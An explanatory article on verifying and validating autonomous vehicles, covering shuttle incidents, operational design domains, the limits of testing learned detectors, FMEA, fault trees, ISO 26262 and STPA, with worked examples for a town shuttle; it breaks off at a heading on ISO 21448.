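# Verification and validation of autonomous systems: testing, risk assessment and failure analysis

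## What it means to verify and validate an autonomous system

Engineers verify and validate a system before they trust it with a task. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether it does what people need in real conditions of use, which includes checking whether the requirements were right. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation, and textbooks such as GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still teach it that way.

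An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an inspection drone, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such systems from automated ones, which execute a sequence of actions that engineers fixed in advance. The distinction matters for checking because an engineer can write down the correct output for every step of a fixed sequence, but not for situations that nobody listed. An autonomous system has to act in such situations, and much of its behaviour now comes from training on data.

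### Meeting the rule and missing the need

On 8 November 2017 a driverless shuttle began carrying passengers round a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas. Its French manufacturer, Navya, had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. That same day it met a truck reversing into an alley. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident brief, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away. The attendant and the passengers waved at the driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it, injuring nobody.

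The shuttle met its written requirement, and measuring its distance from the truck would have confirmed this. A human driver would probably have sounded the horn or backed away. The shuttle's attendant could have sounded the horn only with a hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver, who was backing into the alley and expected the shuttle to stop farther away, and it named the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. The brief does not describe this as a validation problem, but the driver's expectation was part of the conditions of use, and the 3-metre rule did not fit it.

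Stopping can also do harm. In February 2020 a shuttle from another French company, EasyMile, braked hard at about 7 miles per hour in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from a seat. According to Insurance Journal (2020), EasyMile said the vehicle "made an emergency stop as it is programmed to do for safety", and US regulators suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles. Smart Columbus (2020), the city's transport programme, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. It expected adjustments to reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

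A system can also fail verification while meeting its users' needs. Suppose a requirement says a vehicle must stop between 2.5 and 3.5 metres from an obstacle, but a cautious setting makes it stop at 4 metres every time. The vehicle fails verification even though it serves everyone on the street well, and it may make more sense to change the requirement than the vehicle. NASA, the US space agency, tells its engineers to keep asking the validation question throughout design, because early on they can still change a product's direction at a tolerable cost.

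### A shuttle in a town centre

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle through its centre at up to 20 km/h, among shoppers who cross wherever they like. The shuttle's hardest task is to brake for pedestrians. Its sensors are cameras and lidars, which measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects, such as pedestrians and parked vans, with their positions. The planner uses the list to predict where each object will go and selects a path and a speed, and the brakes, steering and motor carry out the plan. A remote operator watches the video and can order the shuttle to stop.

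*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls this pattern "sense-understand-decide-act". The detector is a learning-enabled component, which means its behaviour comes from training, here on many thousands of street pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians. The planner in this example follows rules that programmers wrote. Other designs train one network to turn camera images into steering commands, though Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found modular designs like this one more common at the time.

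The remote operator is part of the system, just as the brakes are. Staff at Navya's control centre in Lyon could watch the Las Vegas shuttle live and had the technical means to drive it, but the network delay made remote driving unsafe, and they did not do it. Anyone who relies on the operator to prevent a collision has to account for that delay.

### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. The town shuttle is in a hazardous state when it is moving and its detector is not reporting people, which is harmless on an empty street but could kill someone on market day. A failure is an event in which a part, or the whole shuttle, stops meeting its requirements, as when a camera cable works loose. Failures cause many hazards, but a hazard can also arise with every part in working order, for instance when low sun shines into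 the camera and the detector's training images contained no such glare.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, multiply the two. Some safety measures affect only one of these factors, but lowering speed affects both. A vehicle travelling at speed v that reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of vt + v²/2a. With half a second of delay and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 6.6 metres to stop from 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) and about 2.4 metres from 10 km/h.

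If a child runs out from behind a van 5 metres ahead of the faster shuttle, the shuttle therefore cannot stop in time, however good its detector is. The risk that remains after all safety measures is called the residual risk. It is never zero for a vehicle that moves among people, so a town that puts the shuttle into service accepts some risk.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day, for which the developers designed the system. Nevada's licence for the Las Vegas shuttle is an example. It confined the vehicle to urban streets and excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas and unmarked roads. It allowed driving at night and in rain, but not in fog, snow or ice. The companies narrowed the domain further by choosing a fully mapped route with right turns only. Farrell and colleagues consider such limits often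 legitimate engineering choices, since they make safe deployment possible. The limits also apply to every safety claim, because evidence gathered inside the domain does not show how the system behaves outside it.

The levels of automation often cited in discussions of driverless vehicles come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, including avoiding crashes. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as the town shuttle, does not need anyone to take over within its operational design domain, and a Level 5 system can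 drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

The levels describe who does what, not how dangerous a system is. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar complained that people had used the levels to influence policy on the mistaken assumption that risk rises with each one. The participants placed the highest risk at the middle levels, presumably because a person there has to take over from a machine that usually operates without help.

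### Why learned components are hard to check

Verification needs a written requirement, and nobody has a complete one for the shuttle's detector. "Report every pedestrian within 15 metres" leaves unclear whether the detector should report a man carrying a door, a child lying on the pavement or a life-size figure on a poster. Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. The requirement also concerns people and distances, while the network's input is pixel values. Troubitsyna and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and treat mapping one to the other as an unsolved problem. In practice, engineers use the marked pictures in place of the missing specification. If those pictures contain hardly any wheelchair users, the shuttle's behaviour will reflect the omission, and test pictures from the same collection are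 unlikely to reveal it.

It is also impossible to test every input. A grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of one million possible values, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Ordinary programs often have too many inputs to test too, but their engineers can see where behaviour changes. If the code compares a distance with 3 metres, a few tests on either side of 3 metres cover many of the possible inputs. Engineers cannot see such boundaries in a trained network, and a small disturbance of the image can change its output. Troubitsyna and colleagues explain that engineers have fault models to guide testing of conventional hardware and software, but still lack a comparable theory for learned models.

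Testers therefore work with samples, and a score on a sample only indicates how the system will perform on similar inputs. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can lead to overconfidence for this reason. If a detector finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in summer photographs, that result is little evidence of how well it will work on a wet evening in November.

Retraining adds a further difficulty because it can introduce new faults while fixing old ones. Suppose the detector keeps missing cyclists at night, and the developer retrains it with ten thousand new night pictures. The new detector may find the cyclists but miss some children in daylight whom the old one found. A programmer who changes one function of an ordinary program can usually trace which other functions depend on it and retest those. Training, however, adjusts numerical weights that many different outputs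 share, so the developer cannot identify the lost detections from a record of the change. Strictly speaking, the old test results apply only to the old detector.

Leaving the software unchanged does not solve the problem. Security teams need to issue updates often, and Troubitsyna and colleagues describe how this conflicts with safety engineers' traditional preference for as few changes as possible. The shuttle's surroundings also change. A new tram line or the growing popularity of electric scooters can invalidate the assumptions behind the shuttle's tests even if its software stays the same.

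### From hazard analysis to a release decision

No single method is enough, so developers collect evidence in stages. They begin with hazard analysis, working out how the shuttle could harm someone. They consider both broken components and interactions among working ones. For the interactions, engineers can use methods such as STPA, which involves searching for unsafe commands and missing feedback. The results become safety requirements, for example that the shuttle must stop at least 2 metres short of any pedestrian in its path.

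Simulation then lets the developers run many thousands of crossings, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. Mathematical proof can cover every case, but only for a model of the shuttle. For example, an engineer might prove that the planner always orders braking in time, provided that the detector reports the pedestrian and the brakes deliver a stated deceleration. Troubitsyna and colleagues therefore describe such proofs as dependent on context. Track tests with dummies check the real brakes and sensors. Driving in the town, at first with an attendant on board, exposes the shuttle to behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. The Las Vegas vehicle encountered the reversing truck on its first day of public service, after its operator had tested it for three weeks.

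In practice, engineers also return to earlier steps in light of later results. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot that hands table legs to a person, in which researchers combined proof, simulation and physical experiments, and used what they learned from one method to correct the models or requirements in another. In a second project, on a robot arm for grasping space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements and then found that some that had appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

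Regulators have adopted much the same sequence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual test tools are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A system must pose no "unreasonable risk" and drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft rules set no single numerical pass mark and based the release decision on a safety case, a structured argument that draws the evidence together (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting after release.

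### From one component to the whole system

Testing the detector very thoroughly is no substitute for this process, because the same detector score is compatible with very different risks for the shuttle as a whole. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 95 per cent of single images and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person for a full second would be 0.05 to the tenth power, about one in ten trillion. But a person in a dark coat against a dark wall is likely to be just as hard to detect in the next image. At the other extreme, all the misses would fall on the same people, and one pedestrian in twenty would go undetected during the entire approach.

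Improving a shuttle's detector can make the shuttle less safe. A more sensitive detector will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms, and each false alarm may cause a stop that throws a standing passenger to the floor. Ellis and colleagues reasonably suppose that a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision with a pedestrian. How much less depends on the speed, the brakes and whether the passengers have seat belts, and a test of the detector measures none of these. Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of systems, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. Lin and Logsdon, in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, likewise caution against assuming that evidence about a model applies to the full system.

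Engineers can still connect the two levels if they state what each part assumes and what it guarantees. Suppose the detector guarantees to report any pedestrian within 15 metres, and the detector and planner together take at most half a second to order braking. At 20 km/h on a dry street, the shuttle stops in 6.6 metres, well within that range. If rain halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs 10.5 metres, which is still within range. On ice, at 0.8 m/s², it needs about 22 metres, so it may not stop in time even though the detector works as well as before. The remedy is to exclude ice from the operational design domain or to drive more slowly.

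The detector's guarantee is the weakest in this chain because, for a learned component, it can only be a probability that testers have estimated from samples. The planner's guarantee may rest on a proof, and confidence in the brakes may rest on years of experience with similar parts. Farrell and colleagues list as an open question how to combine such different kinds of results into one defensible argument, and whether anyone can quantify the overall confidence.

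## Ranking risks by how components fail

Hazard analysis often starts with the parts, because engineers have long records of how hoses, pumps and circuit boards break. In the usual method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one part at a time, ask how it could fail, and work out how that would affect the whole vehicle. The US Department of Defense coined the term in a 1949 military standard, as Brewer, Becker and colleagues note in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a study for the US road safety regulator. AIAG (2019), a North American car industry group, describes FMEA as the industry's most commonly used risk analysis method.

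### Scoring the brakes and the detector

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) divides FMEA into seven steps. For the town shuttle's brakes, a team would first state the function, which is to slow the vehicle at 4 m/s² whenever the planner commands it. The team would then list the failure modes, or ways the brakes could fail. They might not act at all, act too weakly or too late, or act without a command. Next, the team would trace the effect of each mode and score its severity from 1 to 10. Weak braking could kill a pedestrian, so it would score 10.

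The fourth step is to find a cause and score how often it occurs. If the cause is a leak in a corroded brake line, and such lines seldom leak, the occurrence score might be 2. The team also scores detection, or how well its tests and inspections would reveal the fault. A pressure test finds nearly all weak lines, which merits another 2. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, here 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 out of a possible 1,000. Finally the team chooses remedies, starting with the highest numbers. Some illustrative entries:

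| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes act too weakly | Corroded line leaks | Shuttle hits a pedestrian | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Detector has no usable picture | Lens heater fails and the lens mists over | Shuttle parks itself and passengers wait | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Detector misses a pedestrian | Low sun, which the training pictures lacked | Shuttle hits a pedestrian | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |

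The detection scale is easy to misread. Al dalain, Beithou and colleagues (2024) describe the usual scale, on which 10 means the most severe, the most frequent or the least detectable. Rismani and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about adapting FMEA to the social harms of machine learning, word the detection scale the other way, so that 10 means the most likely to be detected. A team that used their wording and still multiplied the scores would give the leaking line about 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 and the missed pedestrian 10 × 5 × 3 = 150, ranking the leak first even though tests almost always catch it.

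An FMEA can be useful without scores for occurrence or detection. Brewer and colleagues studied a generic system for keeping a car in its lane and stopped the analysis after listing causes, because without a specific design they had no data on frequencies or controls. They still derived safety requirements from the failure modes.

### Why the product misleads

In the table above, the leaking brake line ranks below the misted lens, so a team working down the list would fix a fault that delays passengers before one that could kill them. The scores are ordinal, which means they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as twice as bad as a 5, which nobody has established. The products are also unevenly spread. None lies between 900 and 1,000, while a trivial fault with scores of 2, 4 and 5 gets the same 40 as the brake line.

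In June 2019 AIAG and the German car industry association, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. Teams still give the three scores, but instead of multiplying them, they look up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. If the priority is High, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also includes this method.

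Severity now counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, found that scores of 9, 6 and 1, in that order, give a High priority although their product is only 54, while scores of 3, 7 and 10 give a Low priority although their product is 210. The action priority is also less sensitive than the product to guessed scores. For example, the occurrence score for low sun is little more than a guess. With a severity of 10 and a detection score of 8, changing occurrence from 2 to 10 would raise the product from 160 to 800, but the action priority would stay High.

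However, the new tables do not correct every odd ranking. The leaking brake line and the misted lens are both rated Low, so the table gives no reason to deal with the brakes first. Panyukov and colleagues also point out that some entries with a detection score of 1 still call for managers' attention, even though that score can mean the design already rules the failure out. They add that the tables rank actions and should not be read as a measure of risk.

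### Combining failures in a fault tree

FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it may miss interactions between them, a limitation that *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the Minuteman missile's launch system, works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with one unwanted event at the top of the tree and trace its possible causes down to basic events whose probabilities they can estimate. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

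Suppose the town shuttle has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other using lidar, and it brakes if either reports a pedestrian. The top event is that the shuttle fails to brake for someone in its path. This happens if the brakes fail OR if channel A misses the person AND channel B does too. Let each channel miss one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and let the brakes fail once in 10 million. If the channels fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities:

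0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

When probabilities are this small, an OR gate's output is close to the sum of its inputs, so the top event has a probability of about 0.00000011, or 1 in 9 million. Nearly all of that comes from the brakes, so an engineer with money for only one improvement would spend it on them.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as a shower that blinds both. That cause alone defeats both channels once in 100,000 encounters. The remaining misses, 0.00009 per channel, coincide by chance less than once in 100 million encounters:

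0.00001 + 0.00009 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000.

The two channels are now a thousand times more likely to fail together than the first calculation suggested, and better brakes would make almost no difference. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because a single cause disables both channels.

Authors disagree about how independently two sensing channels fail. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats them as independent and squares the failure probability. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, accepts that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that they cause different errors. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses, and these errors do not amount to both sensors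 missing the same object. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a counterexample. Radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at once. Using different kinds of sensor reduces such shared weaknesses but does not eliminate them.

Some measurements exist for neural networks, though not for road sensors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that if two channels each fail with a small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². With a correlation of 0.1, both of the shuttle's channels would miss the same pedestrian about once in 100,000 encounters, as before. In the paper's experiments, pairs of simple networks were trained to classify small pictures of letters, animals and machines.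 Even when the two networks learned from separate pictures, their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.6. With that correlation, both of the shuttle's channels would miss the same pedestrian about once in 17,000 encounters, so the second channel would catch only four in ten of the first one's misses.

Those networks and pictures were far simpler than anything on a vehicle, and the 0.6 figure may not carry over to a camera paired with a lidar. Even so, the result means a developer has to demonstrate that channels fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system, which removes much of the appeal of testing each channel separately.

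### How aviation uses the same tools

Civil aviation combines these methods in one process, set out in SAE International's guideline ARP4761A (2023). Engineers first list how each aircraft function could fail and classify the consequences. A catastrophic failure condition may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a major one once in 100,000. Engineers then use fault trees to divide each limit among the parts, and later check these smaller limits against the finished design's failure rates, many of which come from FMEA.

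Engineers check the AND gates with a separate common-cause analysis. They examine each compartment for anything that could disable everything inside it, such as a burst pipe. They also consider outside events, such as a bird strike, and look for defects that duplicate parts might share, including software errors. The shuttle's two channels would need the same analysis before anyone multiplied their failure probabilities.

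### Rating a hazard when nobody is driving

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a 2011 standard on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, to help decide how rigorously to develop a system. It rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability runs from C0 for hazards that are generally controllable to C3 for those that are difficult or impossible to control.

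Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, combines them by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 yields level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 yield C, B and A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management. The total is shorthand for a table in the standard, so unlike the risk priority number, it does not rely on the scales being true measurements. For hardware, level D has a target of at most 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours.

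An attentive driver can lower a failure's rating. Brewer and colleagues rated the unexpected loss of lane centring B when an attentive driver could take the wheel, and D when the driver was not engaged or the car drove itself. The rule can produce this difference, since with S3 and E4, moving from C1 to C3 raises the total from 8 to 10. They rated insufficient braking D even with an attentive driver, who can do little to compensate for missing brakes. The shuttle's brakes would therefore keep the rating they had in an ordinary vehicle, but its steering might need a stricter one.

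ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include passengers and passers-by. Strictly speaking, this includes a pedestrian jumping aside, but a town is unlikely to want to rely on that. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, so they assumed C3 for every hazard. The scale then no longer distinguishes a slight pull to the left, which a driver would correct without thinking, from a fault that no driver could correct.

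*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that automating an existing vehicle places stricter requirements on some of its parts than their designers had in mind, so developers have to analyse those parts again. Switching off a faulty function and leaving the rest to the driver is also no longer a safe response.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures to fill the gap. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They want developers to state the conditions under which each claim holds, since a plan to pull over is of little use when the shoulder is blocked. The proposal supplements the standard, and developers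 would still have to decide what level of each measure is good enough.

### Where learned components do not fit

These methods suit hardware because their assumptions hold reasonably well for it. Brake lines wear out in familiar ways, so engineers can use records of similar lines to estimate an occurrence score. Two lines that follow separate routes seldom burst at the same time. A team can also list most of the ways a valve can fail before building the vehicle, when changes are still cheap.

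Software does not wear out, and Schildbach explains that its errors usually come from wrong specifications or coding mistakes. Independent teams writing the same program also tend to make the same errors, he adds, so duplicating software gives little protection. For this reason, aviation has traditionally not assigned software a failure probability. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), aviation guidelines instead require more rigorous development for software whose errors would have worse consequences. Such rigour helps less with a trained network, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

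Pai therefore departs from convention and puts a learned detector into a fault tree as a basic event. In the example, the detector is part of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The tree allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least 6. If it misses the sign in one image out of ten and the misses are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. Checking the detector's error rate closely enough would take at least 26,393 independent test images.

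The calculation gives testers a concrete target for a learned component, but it depends heavily on the misses being independent. As with the pedestrian in a dark coat, they may cluster. If they all fell on the same signs, the detector would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times its budget.

Failure probability also means something different for a network than for a brake line. Pai notes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Only its inputs vary by chance, so its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. A team would therefore have to re-estimate the occurrence score of 5 for low sun for each town, and perhaps for each season.

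There is also no complete list of failure modes to score. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) applies ratings in the style of ISO 26262 to perception networks, and for missed objects in unseen conditions it sets the goal of reliable detection in "previously unseen driving scenarios". But exposure is hard to rate for conditions that nobody has identified. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* suggests a more workable approach, applying the older methods to the training data. A fault tree can trace a missed pedestrian back to a shortage of pedestrian examples, and an FMEA can cover labelling errors and missing scenarios. Both methods still depend on someone suspecting the gap. The low-sun miss is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design that can do harm even though nothing has broken.

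## Finding unsafe interactions when nothing has broken

An FMEA or a fault tree starts from something that fails. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that engineers who look only for failures will miss many accidents, because parts that work as specified can still cause harm together. She developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. ISO 21448, a car industry standard, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design, such as the shuttle detector's trouble with low sun.

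### Accidents as a problem of control

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The most probable explanation for the loss is that the software registered a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface, without any part having broken. Nobody recovered the lander to confirm this.

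In a less serious example, a rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the ship's motion triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson explains that traditional methods divide a system into parts, examine each part alone and then combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops or other indirect links connect them. Brake lines nearly meet these conditions, but software and people do not because they react to each other. In her accident model, STAMP, an accident happens when the system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a wrong command, missing information or a rule that does not suit the situation.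 Investigators use the same model to study past accidents.

Leveson and Thomas chose their examples to make a point, so the examples show that such accidents occur but not how common they are. A careful team using FMEA might also have listed "engines shut off too early" as a failure mode for the lander. But the team would still have had to work out why correct software would shut them off early, and STPA gives analysts a procedure for doing that.

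### Losses, hazards and controllers

In the first of STPA's four steps, the team lists the losses that it wants to prevent. For the town shuttle these might be injury to people in the street, injury to passengers, and damage to vehicles. The team then identifies the hazards that could lead to them:

- The shuttle moves within 2 metres of a pedestrian in its path.
- The shuttle slows too sharply for standing passengers to keep their balance.
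- The shuttle stands where another vehicle is likely to hit it.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components when listing hazards. A team that writes "the detector misses a pedestrian" has already settled on one cause and may overlook others. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten. Reversing each hazard gives a first safety constraint, such as the 2-metre stopping requirement.

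In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the remote operator at the top, the planner in the middle and the moving vehicle at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up it, including the video for the operator and the detector's list of objects for the planner. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. The planner's includes the shuttle's speed and the pedestrians' positions.

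Drawing the diagram alone can reveal a problem. The operator sees the street but may not know whether the detector has found the woman stepping off the kerb. An operator who waits to see whether the shuttle brakes will probably act too late, because at 20 km/h the shuttle travels 5.6 metres every second. The operator and the planner can also issue conflicting commands, so the designers have to decide whether the planner may drive on after the operator orders a stop.

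The result depends on who draws the diagram. If the team forgets the contractor who cleans the camera lenses, none of the later steps will prompt them to ask what happens when the contractor skips a day. Leveson and Thomas point out that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, because analysts examine both. That does not help when the team has left something out. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, write that teams typically need an experienced facilitator and have limited success without one.

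However, Thomas and Van Houdt report that practitioners with standard training consistently found the known flaws in an aircraft engine controller, although their summary gives no figures. FMEA relies on judgement too. The occurrence score for low sun, for example, was a guess.

### Four ways a braking command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts take each command in turn and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. They consider four kinds of unsafe control action. For the planner's braking command, the table might begin like this:

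| Kind of unsafe action | Example for the braking command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path | Shuttle too close to a pedestrian |
| Given when harmful | The planner commands full braking when the path is clear and passengers are standing | Stop too sharp for passengers |
| Wrong time or order | The planner commands braking more than half a second after a pedestrian enters the path | Shuttle too close to a pedestrian |
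| Wrong duration | The planner stops commanding braking while the shuttle is still moving towards a pedestrian | Shuttle too close to a pedestrian |

Every entry must state the situation, because the same command can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Full braking while passengers are standing is dangerous on an empty street but necessary when a child runs out. A command's strength can also make it harmful, so the second row could include braking too gently to stop the shuttle in time.

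The table doesn't show which of these actions is most likely. Rismani and colleagues, whose interviews on social harms also covered STPA, note that it does not focus on likelihood as FMEA does. Leveson and Thomas leave likelihood out deliberately. They describe STPA as a worst-case method and keep an unsafe action in the table even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. As an example of a badly wrong estimate, they cite a manufacturer that had calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

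A team can still rank the entries by the severity of the losses they lead to, but a fatal scenario that arises every week would then rank equally with one that arises once a century. A town deciding whether to accept the shuttle's residual risk needs to know how often each scenario arises. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies the method to the most capable AI models, argues that expert judgement may be the best option where data are scarce. That argument is weaker for the shuttle, because its developer can measure how often the detector loses sight of people. STPA can identify what to measure, but the frequencies have to come from tests, simulation or service records.

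### From an unsafe command to a design requirement

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Take the last row of the table. Suppose the programmers wrote the planner to release the brakes as soon as the detector's list shows nobody in the path. Braking from 20 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds, during which the camera takes 14 images. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 95 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

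1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

In about half of all stops, the planner would briefly release the brakes while someone was still in front of the shuttle. A single missed image might not matter much, but the detector could lose a person in a dark coat for half a second. At 10 km/h, the shuttle would roll about 1.4 metres in that time, using up most of its 2-metre margin. This could happen while the detector, planner and brakes all meet their specifications.

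The team can turn this into a design requirement:

*Once the planner has commanded braking for a pedestrian, it must continue to do so until the shuttle has stopped, unless the detector reports that the person has left the path.*

Under this rule, the planner must no longer treat a person's disappearance from the list as evidence that the person has gone. The misses come from the detector, but the planner would still need this rule if the detector were somewhat better.

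The team then has to check the requirement against the rest of the table. If the detector falsely reports a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000, this happens about every 17 minutes. Such an error caused a brief touch of the brakes under the old rule, but could cause a complete stop under the new one, which is the hazard in the second row. The team might therefore also require the detector to report a pedestrian in two consecutive images before the planner brakes. That would delay braking by a tenth of a second and lengthen the stopping distance by about 0.6 metres.

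Leveson and Thomas give a similar scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes. The anti-skid function can momentarily bring the measured wheel speed to zero during landing. The brake controller's process model then indicates that the aircraft has stopped, so the controller does not command braking.

Google, which uses STPA to prevent outages, has described how wrong feedback led to an outage in 2021. An automatic tool reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its allowance. The tool received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone, and the reduction caused the outage when it took effect. Engineers had put much effort into the tool's calculations but understood its input data less well, a pattern Google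 says it has seen repeatedly in its STPA work.

In other loss scenarios, the vehicle does not carry out a correct command, so the leaking brake line from the FMEA also appears in the STPA.

It is difficult to know when to stop writing scenarios. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but that does not guarantee that the entries under each kind are complete. For example, "not given when a pedestrian is in the path" could cover people on crutches, people behind umbrellas and people lying down, and each may have a different explanation. Klein (2025), presenting the method to reliability engineers, nevertheless describes its output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

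In practice, budgets often limit how thorough an analysis can be. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a staff training programme that two facilitators and the programme's owner limited to about an hour a week for four months, or some 50 hours in total. The presentation calls the result accurate but "not exhaustive". Mylius suggests concentrating on the unsafe actions that lead to the most serious losses. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the team still has no measure of what it has missed.

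### Functional insufficiency and ISO 21448

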